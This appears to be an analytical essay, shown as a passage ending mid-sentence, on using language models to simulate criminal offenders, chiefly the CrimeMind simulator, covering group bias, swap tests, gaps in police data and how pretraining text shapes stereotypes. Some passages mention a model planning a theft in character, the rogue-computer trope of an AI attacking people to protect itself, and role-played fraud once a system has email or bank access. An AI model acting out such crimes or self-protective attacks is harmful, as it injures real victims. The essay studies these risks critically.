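# Pretraining biases in language models that role-play crime, and what prompts and fine-tuning can do about them

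## Language models as simulated offenders

Criminologists study crime with computer simulations in which artificial residents, offenders and police move around an artificial city, and the researcher observes where offences happen. Traditionally, the researcher writes rules for how each simulated person behaves. Some researchers now use a large language model instead. The simulation sends the model a description of a person and a situation, and the model's reply determines whether that person commits a crime.

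A language model's replies when it plays an offender depend on its training text, which is full of claims about who commits crimes and how. The model may judge people differently because of their ethnicity, nationality or sex. It may also engage in the wrongdoing, for instance by planning a theft in the first person when the researcher wanted only a forecast. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

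### From training text to character

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens so far and $w_{n+1}$ is the next one. After "He slipped the phone into his", for example, "pocket" has a high probability and "piano" a low one. To produce a reply, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same input can give different replies.

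The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token better. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the text, whether or not the text is true or fair. The result is a base model. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. In one common method, people rate the model's replies, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In another, a second language model rates the replies. Researchers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset they choose.

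A prompt is the text a user gives a trained model. It affects the reply but does not change the model's weights. Chat products usually put a hidden system prompt before the conversation, with standing instructions on how the model should behave. Either kind of prompt can assign a persona, an identity such as "a retired police officer from Leeds".

Shanahan and colleagues explain the effect of a phrase like that as role-play. If a text introduces a retired police officer, its most plausible continuation is the sort of thing such a person would say. These characters come from the novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles in the training text. In their examples, a suitably prompted model plays a part from a familiar plot, such as the rejected lover or the rogue computer that attacks people to protect itself. The thief is surely just as familiar. A model that plays a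 shoplifter therefore draws on what people have written about shoplifters, probably little of which was written by shoplifters themselves.

Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare a language model to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a single part, because the model starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the text goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without settling on an object. If the player regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

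A prompt that describes a simulated offender as Dan, aged 20 and out of work, leaves most details about him open, and the model can fill them in differently on each run. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats Dan, and a researcher needs many. The model draws the missing details from its training text, so one word about nationality can bring in a whole stereotype.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they say it is unclear how later fine-tuning affects their role-play account. Commercial chatbots have had extensive post-training, so the account is a better guide to where a model's characters come from than to which of them a chatbot will still play.

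### Simulating crime with agents

Simulations of offenders are older than language models. *Agent-Based Modeling in Criminology* (Birks, Groff and Malleson, 2025) explains agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals (the agents) each act on their own characteristics and circumstances, and the researcher observes the pattern that their encounters produce. Offender agents might walk a street network, assess the people they meet and sometimes rob one. If the robberies cluster on a few corners, the model has produced a crime hotspot that nobody programmed into it, which is an example of emergence.

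Criminologists like simulations because they rarely observe the decisions behind a crime statistic. They can change one variable in a simulated city, hold the rest constant and run it again. They can also record events that no police force could log, such as when an agent comes close to offending but does not.

Many of these models rest on routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in 1979. In this theory, a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. The guardian can be a police officer, a shop assistant or a neighbour. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of people inclined to commit it does not. Elizabeth Groff tested this with a model of street robbery, one of those that Birks and colleagues review. When she had the agents spend more time away from home but kept the proportions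 of potential offenders and victims fixed, the likelihood of victimization rose.

Code that implements the theory tends to be crude. For example, an agent might steal whenever an item is worth more than £10 and no guard is within 15 metres. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose *CrimeMind* simulates crime in American cities, argue that such rules oversimplify how people perceive and decide, and that they predict real crime patterns poorly. A language model can instead take in a situation described in ordinary words, such as a dim street or a distracted cashier, and return a decision with a reason.

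Birks and colleagues consider it a strength of agent-based modelling that writing the code forces researchers to state every assumption. If ethnicity does not appear in a rule, the rule cannot use it. That guarantee is lost when a language model replaces the rule, because the assumptions are then in the model's weights, and researchers can find them only by testing the model.

### Two ways of asking

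A researcher can put the decision to the model in more than one way. An in-character prompt tells the model to be the person and choose as that person:

> You are Dan. You are 20, out of work and short of money. You are in a supermarket, holding a jar of coffee. The only guard is at the far door. Do you pay, put it back or walk out with it? Answer as Dan.

An expert frame gives the model the same facts and asks it to reason about Dan as a specialist:

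> You are a criminologist. Dan is 20, out of work and short of money. He is in a supermarket, holding a jar of coffee. The only guard is at the far door. How likely is he to walk out without paying? Give a percentage and your reasons.

Both prompts contain the three ingredients of routine activity theory: Dan's lack of money, the coffee and the distant guard. In character as Dan, the model writes something like "I put it under my coat and go", and the simulation can log a theft at once. As the criminologist, it gives a probability, say 15%, so the simulation has to draw a random number to decide whether Dan steals. With a hundred agents like Dan, it would log about fifteen thefts. Asking the criminologist for only a yes or no would discard that probability. If the model gave its more likely answer every time, it would say no for all hundred, and the simulation would log no thefts.

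*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) draws a similar distinction for ordinary chatbots, with one task in which the model plays a character and another in which it talks about one.

A model asked to answer as a criminologist is also playing a character. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a dialogue system has no true voice underneath its roles and is "role-play all the way down". Giving the model an expert role thus moves it from text about thieves towards text about people who study thieves. That text may well be calmer and better informed, but it also includes a long history of experts who were confidently wrong about whole groups of people, so nobody should assume that the role makes the model's judgement fair.

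### Group bias and direct imitation

Group bias is a difference in the model's judgement caused by a demographic attribute alone. The standard way to look for it is a swap test, in which researchers run Dan's case many times, run it again with only his nationality changed, and compare the results. If the criminologist's estimate is 15% for a British Dan and 30% for a Romanian one, the model fails the test.

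Direct imitation is output in which the model voices or plans the unethical act instead of describing or predicting it. "I put it under my coat" is a mild case. A page of working advice in Dan's voice on defeating the shop's security tags would be worse.

The criminologist with the 15% and 30% estimates shows group bias without imitation. Its reply could be sober and polite throughout, so a filter for harmful text would not stop it. An in-character model that planned the theft with enthusiasm, and did so equally often for a British, a Romanian and a Nigerian Dan, would show imitation without group bias in the decision. A system can also have both faults, for example if it plays thieves readily and foreign thieves even more readily.

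Imitated crime and group bias also cause different harms. In a closed simulation, an imitated theft is only text, and a researcher may even want it. The danger grows when the model can act. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a system can send email or access a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and a fraud victim would take little comfort from learning that the model was playing a character. Group bias does harm even without such tools if someone believes the simulation and sends police to the neighbourhoods it marks.

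### Recorded crime as a yardstick

Someone might defend the biased criminologist by arguing that the groups really do differ and that a faithful simulator should show it. Evidence for such differences often comes from recorded crime, meaning the offences that appear in police data. Researchers also evaluate simulators against police data. Zeng and colleagues, for example, treat police incident reports as the ground truth for theirs.

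Police data miss many crimes. The US government surveys a national sample of households about the crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, use this survey to estimate that police learned of about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations. The share ranged by offence from 75% for motor vehicle theft to 25% for the broad category of other household theft. Some victims don't report a crime because they fear reprisal, while others doubt that the police would help or think the matter too trivial.

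Dan's offence is a particularly bad case. Police in England and Wales recorded 530,643 shop thefts in the year to March 2025, while convenience stores alone reported 6.2 million to their trade association, according to the trade magazine Convenience Store. The association benefits from a high count, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same thefts, but its figure is more than eleven times the police one. *Retail crime edges down as industry takes stronger action*, from the British Retail Consortium (BRC), discusses a 4% fall in recorded shoplifting in the year to March 2026. Either less theft or fewer calls to the police could have caused that fall.

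The UK's Office for National Statistics says that changes in recording practice have made police figures "better indicators of police activity than crime trends", above all for violence. It still prefers them to its own survey for homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons. Survey estimates also vary with the questionnaire, so the true number of crimes is unknown. In 2024 the US National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) ran its old questionnaire alongside a new one, each on about half of the sample. The old version gave an estimate of 6.7 million violent victimizations for the year, and the new one gave 8.2 million (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*).

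The gaps in police data are unlikely to be equally large everywhere, so a simulator that learns from the data may misjudge which areas have more crime than others. Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026), in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, tested how uneven gaps affect a program that forecasts crime from Chicago police records. They randomly deleted records within neighbourhoods chosen by ethnic make-up and compared the forecasts with those from the full data. A predicted crime that matched no record counted as potential over-policing, and a recorded crime that the program missed counted as potential under-policing. Deleting records from an area with one majority group generally lowered predicted over-policing for that group and raised predicted under-policing. The shifts were largest for Black residents. Because the deletions were simulated,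 the study measures how sensitive such forecasts are to missing records, not how Chicago's police behave.

Earlier forecasting work on Chicago, which Jiang and colleagues cite, looked for bias in enforcement and linked it to neighbourhood disadvantage. When crime rose, arrests went up in wealthier neighbourhoods and down in poorer ones, which would be consistent with police moving scarce officers to wealthier areas. Arrest data in such a city partly reflect where police were sent.

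Two invented neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, each have 100 thefts, but police record 60 in Northside and 30 in Southside. A simulator scored against police records gets a perfect score if it produces 60 and 30. If the shops, guards and incomes are alike in both places, it can reach that score only by treating Northside's residents as twice as ready to steal. If most of those residents belong to one ethnic group, the scoring has rewarded group bias. Fidelity, the match between simulated behaviour and real people's behaviour, would require 100 thefts in each neighbourhood.

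Better data would not remove the difficulty entirely. Birks and colleagues stress that several different mechanisms can generate the same crime pattern, so matching a real pattern shows only that a mechanism could be the right one. A cluster of thefts around a station might come from agents who respond to crowds and absent guards. It might equally come from a model that rates one ethnic group as more criminal, in a city where that group lives near the station. Both could produce the same map, so the researcher would have to run swap tests on the individual decisions to tell them apart.

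## How one crime simulator turns a profile into a decision

CrimeMind, Zeng and colleagues' crime simulator, makes tens of thousands of decisions like Dan's in a run. They published its prompts, so a reader can trace how the model gets from an offender's profile to a decision and see where it has to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

### The simulated city

Each run simulates Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles or New York. The researchers divide the city into census block groups, the neighbourhood-sized units of the US census, and assign each one data such as population and average income. They add 4,000 ordinary residents, 1,000 offender agents and 500 police officers. Offenders make up a fifth of the civilians, a share that Zeng and colleagues take from FBI testimony to a US Senate committee in 1996.

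A run lasts 50 time steps. A conventional program, not the language model, moves the agents around the city. At each step, the simulation sends the language model at least one prompt per offender, or about 50,000 prompts over the run. The model's reply determines whether the offender commits a crime, and against whom. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which is cheap to run but small and, by the standards of late 2026, old.

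### The decision as a function

Anyone can read a hand-written rule for shop theft, with its £10 and 15-metre thresholds. CrimeMind's decision has this form instead:

$$(y, j, r) \sim M_\theta(x, T, e, c)$$

Here $x$ is the offender's profile, $T$ the list of possible targets, $e$ the surroundings and $c$ some facts about the city. $M_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$. Its reply contains a decision $y$ (1 for a crime, 0 for none), a target $j$ if there is a crime, and a written reason $r$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the reply is drawn at random from the model's probabilities.

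The prompt describes $x$, $T$, $e$ and $c$ in ordinary words. It doesn't specify trade-offs, such as how many extra police officers would cancel out one previous conviction. Those are in $\theta$, along with everything else the model learned about crime.

Group bias in the decision would appear in the probability of a crime, $p(x, T, e, c) = \Pr(y = 1)$. CrimeMind never obtains this probability. The model must answer true or false, so each reply is a single random outcome whose underlying probability has not been measured.

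### The offender's profile

Zeng and colleagues begin with a system prompt that casts the model as "an expert criminologist" who predicts what potential criminals will do. This is an expert frame, but a less pure one than the criminologist's prompt for Dan, because the model must assess the offender from outside and also "simulate a detailed internal reasoning process" for the offender. The prompt also describes a criminal agent as one "very likely to commit a crime", which presumably raises the model's estimate of that likelihood before it has read anything about the person.

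The main prompt opens with the city, its mayor, the mayor's party and the administration's general strategy. This already gives the model something to have opinions about, since its training text is full of arguments over which party is soft on crime. Step 1 then turns to the offender's motivation. For an invented offender in Chicago, its fields might contain:

> Gender: male
> Race: white
> Residence: Bridgeport
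> Criminal record: two thefts
> Current location: the Loop

Zeng and colleagues tell the model to judge motivation from these attributes. They add questions about the criminal record, such as whether it suggests desperation or opportunism, but include no questions or explanation for race and gender. They thus have the model treat race and gender as evidence of motive without indicating which way either should count, so the direction can come only from the model's weights. Routine activity theory doesn't require either field.

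Other parts of the profile can indirectly reflect group membership. A criminal record partly reflects how often the police stopped someone. The profile also has a field for the offender's past trajectory, with a question about whether it suggests "desensitization to crime". If the trajectory lists places, an agent could look hardened just because the movement program sent it through a poor district.

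Place names carry their own associations. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven language models, including Qwen2.5-7B, to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The prompts identified each neighbourhood by its name, its coordinates or both. Given only coordinates, Qwen2.5-7B rated all the Chicago neighbourhoods almost the same, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, compared with 0.61 when it was given names.

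Some of that variation could reflect accurate knowledge of where crime is high. To separate knowledge from stereotype, Nguyen and Lin formed 28 pairs of Los Angeles neighbourhoods with similar rates of violent crime. In each pair, one neighbourhood was at least half Hispanic and the other at most a quarter. Qwen2.5-7B rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood 0.31 points less safe on average. The pairs could still differ in income, but a regression that controlled for both crime and income also showed lower ratings for more Hispanic neighbourhoods. Across the city, the model's ratings had no reliable relationship with recorded violent crime, so they followed ethnicity more clearly than danger.

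The many local statistics in CrimeMind's prompt may not cancel the effect of a neighbourhood's name. Nguyen and Lin gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, each neighbourhood's true crime ranking, and the penalty for Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles remained. Their model rated a walk rather than predicting an offence, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The effect also depends on how a simulator identifies the place. CrimeMind's printed template has only a blank for the residence, but in a case study Zeng and colleagues identify a block group by a 12-digit census code. Such a code might mean as little to the model as coordinates do, but Nguyen and Lin did not test codes.

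### Targets, guardians and the verdict

In step 2 the model reads a list of potential targets and assesses which would appeal to this offender. If the descriptions include the targets' race or sex, the model's learned associations about victims affect this assessment, as its associations about offenders affected step 1.

Step 3 covers guardianship. The model receives the number of police officers on patrol, a written description of the block group and a safety score between 0 and 1. It also receives the population, average income, poverty rate, housing value and number of "points of interest", such as shops. Some fields include a hypothesis about crime. For the poverty rate, it is that "economic desperation" might lower the threshold for crime. That may be a fair hypothesis, but the prompt doesn't mention that neighbours in a poor area may watch over each other's homes, and a model that follows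 the hint will tend to simulate more crime in poor areas. In a segregated city, that can also mean more simulated crime wherever one ethnic group lives.

In step 4, the model weighs motivation, targets and the risk of getting caught, then reaches a verdict of true or false. Zeng and colleagues ask the model to reason step by step but to output only a short structured record. The record starts with the verdict, followed by the target and then the reasoning, so a model that follows the format gives its verdict before writing any reasoning.

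The written reason is thus an explanation after the fact. It might mention the offender's record and the empty street but leave out race, even if changing the race field would have changed the verdict, so reading the reasons is a poor way to look for group bias.

### Safety scores from street photographs

The safety score in step 3 is based on Google Street View photographs. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, rates photographs from each block group, and the simulation uses the average rating.

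The prompt tells the model to act as a Chicago resident trained in public safety and gives it a rubric for scoring nine features from 1 to 5, including lighting, pedestrian activity and the protection on shopfronts. A street gets 5 for buildings in excellent condition and 1 for dilapidated ones with extensive hiding places. It gets 5 for no graffiti and 1 for heavy graffiti with "strong territorial markings". If the image doesn't show a feature, such as police, the model must assume it is absent.

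With the first version of this prompt, the model's scores matched human ratings only moderately. Zeng and colleagues had ten people rate the perceived safety of each of 100 street images on a three-point scale. The correlation between the model's scores and the human averages was 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. They then gave a stronger model, GPT-4o, the current prompt, some of the outputs it had produced and the agreement figures, and had GPT-4o propose a better prompt. After several rounds, the correlation reached 0.79.

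That is a large improvement, but Zeng and colleagues kept only 30 of the 100 images for evaluation. If the 0.79 comes from those 30, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.90 because of sampling error. A constant error also doesn't affect the correlation. If the model scored every street 0.2 too low, the correlation would still be 0.79, but the offender agents would treat every street as an easier place to commit a crime.

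The raters agreed closely, with a reliability coefficient above 0.99. But raters who agree can still share a prejudice, and there is good evidence that people in Chicago share one when they judge streets. *Seeing Disorder* (Sampson and Raudenbush, 2004) compared the disorder that residents perceived with the disorder on their streets. *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* (2005), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes how observers drove slowly down every street in nearly 500 block groups while cameras filmed both sides. The researchers also interviewed more than 3,500 residents about litter, graffiti, public drinking and similar problems.

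When Sampson and Raudenbush controlled for each area's ethnic make-up and poverty, the link between observed physical disorder and the disorder residents perceived disappeared, and the link with observed social disorder fell by half. Before that adjustment, the observers' records had seemed to explain most of the differences in perceived disorder between areas. Perceived disorder rose with the share of Black residents in an area, among residents of every ethnic group, including Black residents. Within the same block group, though, Black residents reported less disorder than white residents. A panel's make-up can therefore affect the scores that a model learns to match.

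Those residents knew who lived around them, whereas CrimeMind's raters saw only photographs. But shop signs and building styles can also reveal who lives on a street, and the rubric gives weight to the same kind of cues that Sampson and Raudenbush studied. So a safety score that matches human impressions could be lower in Black neighbourhoods than their streets warrant. The low score then goes into the step 3 prompt, which describes it as something that may encourage crime. Race could still affect the decision in this way even if someone deleted the race field.

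A simulator of offenders arguably needs to match perceived safety rather than an objective measure of it, because offenders also act on how a street looks to them. But CrimeMind uses raters in place of offenders without any evidence that the two groups see streets alike.

Leaving the raters out would not give a neutral score either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) showed four vision models the same street photographs under different personas. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from the same family as CrimeMind's decision model, classed 21.6% of the photographs as unsafe both when the prompt named no identity and when it named a white observer, but 44.0% when it named a Black observer. In all four models, the answers without a persona agreed more with the male persona's answers than with the female persona's. CrimeMind's "Chicago resident"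 has no stated race or sex, so the model may well fill them in.

### Accuracy in four cities

Zeng and colleagues' main measure is the hit rate, the share of hotspots in police records that the simulation also identifies. The table gives the hit rate at the most lenient of the three settings they report.

| City | CrimeMind | Best rule-based model | Image-based model | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
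| Chicago | 0.7157 | 0.6607 | 0.5982 | 0.4796 |
| Dallas | 0.6375 | 0.5556 | 0.5897 | 0.4307 |
| Los Angeles | 0.5568 | 0.4681 | 0.4894 | 0.4307 |
| New York | 0.5164 | 0.5035 | 0.4126 | 0.4258 |

The rule-based models are older agent-based simulations, and the image-based one estimates crime rates directly from street photographs. CrimeMind finds the most hotspots in every city, though its lead in New York is slim. But in both Chicago and Los Angeles, one of the rule-based models reproduces the overall distribution of crime across the city more closely, so Zeng and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that CrimeMind beats all its rivals on all measures.

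None of these figures can show that the decisions are fair, and Chicago is an especially unsuitable city for testing fairness. Nguyen and Lin calculated a correlation of 0.75 between the share of Black residents and the recorded rate of violent crime across its 77 official community areas. A simulator that responded only to race could therefore get a good hit rate there.

The researchers also ran an ablation test in Chicago, removing parts of CrimeMind one at a time and rerunning it. The hit rate fell from 0.7157 to 0.6222 without the steps based on routine activity theory, and to 0.6957 without the safety score. Removing the safety score also made the match with the overall distribution of crime much worse. The score evidently helps the simulator reproduce police data. This could be because it captures real guardianship, or because the raters' impressions and the police records follow the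 same racial geography.

Removing the static urban features, which include demographic and economic data about each block group, lowered the hit rate only to 0.7102, though the loss was larger at the strictest setting, from 0.5221 to 0.4980. CrimeMind could still depend on demographics despite the small drop, because this ablation removes only data about areas. As the paper describes it, the offender's own race and gender stay in step 1. The safety score and the written description of the street also remain, and either can stand in for the income of an area.

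When the researchers removed all information about the surroundings, CrimeMind still scored 0.6495. They present this as better than the traditional models, but the best of those scored slightly higher. The model had little information left beyond the offender, the targets and the city, so a good part of CrimeMind's performance must come from the profile, the movement program or the model's existing associations with the place.

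The choice of language model also has little effect on the hit rate. Zeng and colleagues tried eight models in Chicago, and seven scored between 0.7021 and 0.7285. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.7102, almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B. In Nguyen and Lin's matched pairs from Los Angeles, GPT-4o-mini rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods 1.19 points lower, a gap nearly four times as large as Qwen2.5-7B's. The two studies used different cities and tasks, so this is only suggestive, but two models with very different biases about places seem able to produce equally accurate hotspot maps.

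In another experiment, the researchers added a description of the Black Lives Matter protests of August 2020 to the Chicago prompts and compared the results with that month's recorded crime. The hit rate at the strictest setting rose from 0.4257 to 0.4478. The model's pretraining data may have included accounts of the unrest, so part of this small gain could come from memory rather than simulated behaviour. The prompts also put an offender's race next to an account of protests about race and policing, a context in which the model might rely more on stereotypes.

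### The missing comparison

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that language models may bring biases from their pretraining data into the agents' decisions, especially for behaviour as sensitive as crime. They use the expert frame to counter this and say it helps to reduce "direct imitation of unethical behavior". They call the frame imperfect and also suggest fine-tuning on specialised, ethically aligned datasets.

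The remedy addresses only part of the problem, because pretraining biases include group bias and the benefit the paper describes concerns imitation. The paper does not compare the remedy with an in-character prompt, so even the claim about imitation is untested. It also reports no swap test.

For CrimeMind, a swap test would take one complete prompt, change "white" to "Black" in the race field and leave every other character as it was. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, state the underlying principle formally. If $f$ is the model's decision and $s$ is a swap that changes only irrelevant features of a case $x$, an unbiased model satisfies

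$$f(x) = f(s(x))$$

for every such swap. They measure violations with the flip rate, the share of cases in which the swap changes the decision.

CrimeMind's verdicts are draws from a probability, so the more informative quantity is the difference

$$\Delta = p(x_{\text{Black}}) - p(x_{\text{white}})$$

Suppose the probability of a crime at each step is 0.62 for the Black offender and 0.55 for the white one. I invented both numbers because nobody has published real ones for CrimeMind. If the situation stays the same throughout a 50-step run, the expected number of crimes is 50 × 0.62 = 31 for the Black offender and 50 × 0.55 = 27.5 for the white one. With 300 Black offender agents in the city, the race field alone would add 3.5 × 300 = 1,050 crimes to the map.

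A flip rate could miss this difference. If the software always took the model's more likely answer, both offenders would commit a crime at every step, because 0.62 and 0.55 are both above one half, and the flip rate would be zero. With probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, the same software would have one offender commit 50 crimes and the other none. An auditor therefore has to test the model with the simulation's sampling settings.

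The auditor also needs many runs. With 100 replies to each version of the prompt, chance alone often produces a gap of about seven percentage points. Detecting a real gap of that size 80% of the time would take nearly 800 replies to each version. The auditor needs control swaps too, because Basu and Chakraborty found that changing punctuation or swapping in a single synonym flipped about 5% of decisions. A demographic swap has to flip more than that before it counts as evidence of bias.

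CrimeMind's real probabilities are probably lower than the invented ones. One simulation of Dallas produced 7,926 crimes. If it had the usual 1,000 offenders and 50 steps, about 16% of the decisions ended in a crime. A seven-point gap matters more at that level. Over 50 steps, an offender with a probability of 0.19 would commit 9.5 crimes on average, over 50% more than the 6 expected at a probability of 0.12.

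Swap tests on other tasks are not a safe basis for guessing the result. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in CrimeMind's main experiments, on decisions with and without information about race and gender. The information moved the model's answers up or down by an average of 1.34 logits (units of log-odds), enough to change a probability of 50% to 79% or 21%. The model systematically favoured some groups, so the shifts were not just noise.

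By contrast, Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 newer models on ten kinds of decision, including criminal sentencing. Demographic swaps flipped no more decisions than control swaps. Smaller shifts in probability may not show up in flip rates, but the result suggests that a bias in Qwen2.5-7B need not appear in its successors.

The direction of any bias is also uncertain. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models rated the urgency of emergency calls with and without a description of the suspect as a Black man. In three of five scenarios, the description made no measurable difference overall. In another, it raised the urgency rating for several models, and in the most racially loaded scenario it lowered the rating for most models, at least in English. Post-training may have made those models more cautious about such cues. CrimeMind's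 model could likewise overcorrect and predict too few crimes by Black offenders, which would also be group bias.

Swapping only the race field would not be enough, because residence and the safety score can carry the same association. An auditor could also replace the safety score with one from a comparable street elsewhere or, if the simulator uses neighbourhood names, swap the names of two neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but different ethnic make-up.

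A bias in these decisions would also affect where crime hotspots appear on the simulated map. Zeng and colleagues report that CrimeMind's offenders commit crimes closer to home than those in the rule-based models, and they regard this as realistic. In a segregated city, extra crimes by one group's agents would therefore tend to fall in that group's own neighbourhoods and appear as hotspots there.

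The researchers also used CrimeMind to evaluate a policing plan in Dallas. Simulated patrols went where simulated crime was highest, and at each step the police arrested the ten most active offenders. Total crime fell from 7,926 to 5,218. Ten arrests per step over 50 steps would remove half of the 1,000 offenders, so the design almost guaranteed a large fall. If the model gave one group a higher probability of crime in the same circumstances, that group's agents would also be arrested first.

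## How training text shapes judgements about groups and crime

CrimeMind's prompts list an offender's race and gender but give no reason why either should matter, so any effect they have on the verdict comes from the model's weights. Pretraining sets most of what those weights encode, and post-training adjusts it. Whether a model connects a group with crime therefore depends on what people have written about that group and how much of the connection remains after post-training.

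### The training objective

During pretraining, a program adjusts the weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. For a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. To get a low loss, the model has to give high probabilities to the words that people actually wrote.

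The training loss measures how well the model predicts text, so a false report of a theft affects it in the same way as a true one, and a theft that nobody wrote about doesn't affect it at all. The model learns how often people write something in a given context, which can be very different from how often it happens.

Suppose a region has 1,000 Islanders and 1,000 Mainlanders. In one year there are 100 thefts, each by a different person, and Islanders commit 40 of them. The local newspapers print 100 stories about theft, but the thief is an Islander in 60. Every story contains the words "The thief came from the", followed by either "islands" or "mainland". If $q$ is the probability that a model gives to "islands" at that point, its average loss on the next word is

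$$L(q) = -0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log (1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = 0.6$. The loss is 0.673 there and 0.754 at the true share of 0.4, so training would push a model that started at 0.4 towards 0.6. More newspapers of the same kind would only make the model settle on 0.6 more precisely.

A crime simulator needs the reverse of this probability. It has an Islander in a shop and needs to know how likely that person is to steal. Bayes' theorem relates the two:

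$$\frac{P(\text{theft} \mid \text{Islander})}{P(\text{theft} \mid \text{Mainlander})} = \frac{P(\text{Islander} \mid \text{theft})}{P(\text{Mainlander} \mid \text{theft})} \times \frac{P(\text{Mainlander})}{P(\text{Islander})}$$

The groups are the same size, so the last fraction is 1. In reality the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, because 4% of Islanders steal and 6% of Mainlanders do. In the newspapers it is 60/40, or 1.5, which makes Islanders look more likely to steal than Mainlanders when they are less likely to. A language model doesn't work through Bayes' theorem when it plays or assesses an Islander, but it will make the same error if it relies on associations from text like this.

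The newspapers could produce the same error without choosing their stories unfairly. Suppose they cover the thefts in the true proportion, with 40 stories about Islanders and 60 about Mainlanders. The reporters assume people come from the mainland by default, so they mention a thief's origin in 90% of the stories about Islanders and only 10% of those about Mainlanders. That gives 36 stories that identify an Islander and 6 that identify a Mainlander. Islanders then make up 86% of the thieves whose origin a reader or a model learns. Every story is true, so fact-checking the training text would not remove the slant.

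News reports also leave out shoppers who pay. If a model's training text includes a lot of crime reporting and crime fiction, thefts make up a far larger share of the shopping trips in that text than of those any shop assistant sees. The model may therefore overestimate how often people steal, whatever group they belong to.

A model learns a probability for each context, although these examples treat it as if it learned one number per group. If the training text also includes a government report with the sentence "Islanders committed 40% of thefts", the model can learn to complete that sentence correctly while still completing the newspaper's sentence with "islands" 60% of the time. The wording of a prompt affects which figure the model's answer reflects. This is a reason to think that an expert frame could change a model's judgement of a group, though it could also lead the model to repeat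 an expert's prejudices.

### Offenders in the news

Real crime coverage misrepresents groups, showing some too often as lawbreakers and others too rarely. In 2000 the communication researchers Travis Dixon and Daniel Linz compared the lawbreakers on television news in Los Angeles and Orange counties with the people police arrested there. Black people made up 37% of the lawbreakers on the news but 21% of those arrested, while Latinos made up 29% of the lawbreakers on the news and 47% of those arrested. White people were also underrepresented as lawbreakers.

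Dixon later examined Los Angeles broadcasts from 2008 to 2012 and no longer found that they overrepresented Black people as perpetrators. White people were still overrepresented as victims and police officers. Coverage can therefore improve, but a language model's training text may include decades of journalism. The training loss doesn't give older articles less weight.

Both comparisons measure the news against official crime data, which partly reflect where police look. If police in Los Angeles arrested Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, the news misrepresented actual offending even more than those figures suggest. Television in one part of California also differs greatly from the mixture of web pages, books and forum posts in a training dataset. The studies show that the 60-for-40 example is realistic, but not how much of a particular model's bias comes from crime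 news.

### Changing the text and training again

Slanted text and slanted models could occur together without one causing the other. Researchers can test for causation directly by changing the text, repeating the training and comparing the models, but they seldom do because pretraining is so expensive.

In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues tested a change to training text without retraining models from scratch, which saved computation. They had trained Pythia, a family of open language models, and saved copies of each model throughout training. They went back to a copy from late in training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished the training again. The change affected the last 7% of the training text, or 21% in one case. The retrained models mostly scored lower on tests of gender stereotypes, and their general language ability hardly changed.

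The original and retrained models had the same design and training history up to the saved copy. Only the pronouns in the later text differed, so the pronouns caused the difference in stereotyping. This is good evidence that word frequencies in pretraining text can produce a social bias, though it concerns gender rather than crime, and the edit was crude. Researchers could apply the same method to crime by swapping the nationalities in news reports used in the final part of training, then running a swap test on Dan.

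Pythia does not show what happens when a developer trains the model further. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated whether a finished model's biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example instructions and answers. They started with two pretrained models: OLMo-7B, whose developers used the Tulu-2 instruction dataset, and T5-11B, whose developers used Flan. They trained each model on its own dataset and on the other's, which they call cross-tuning, and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

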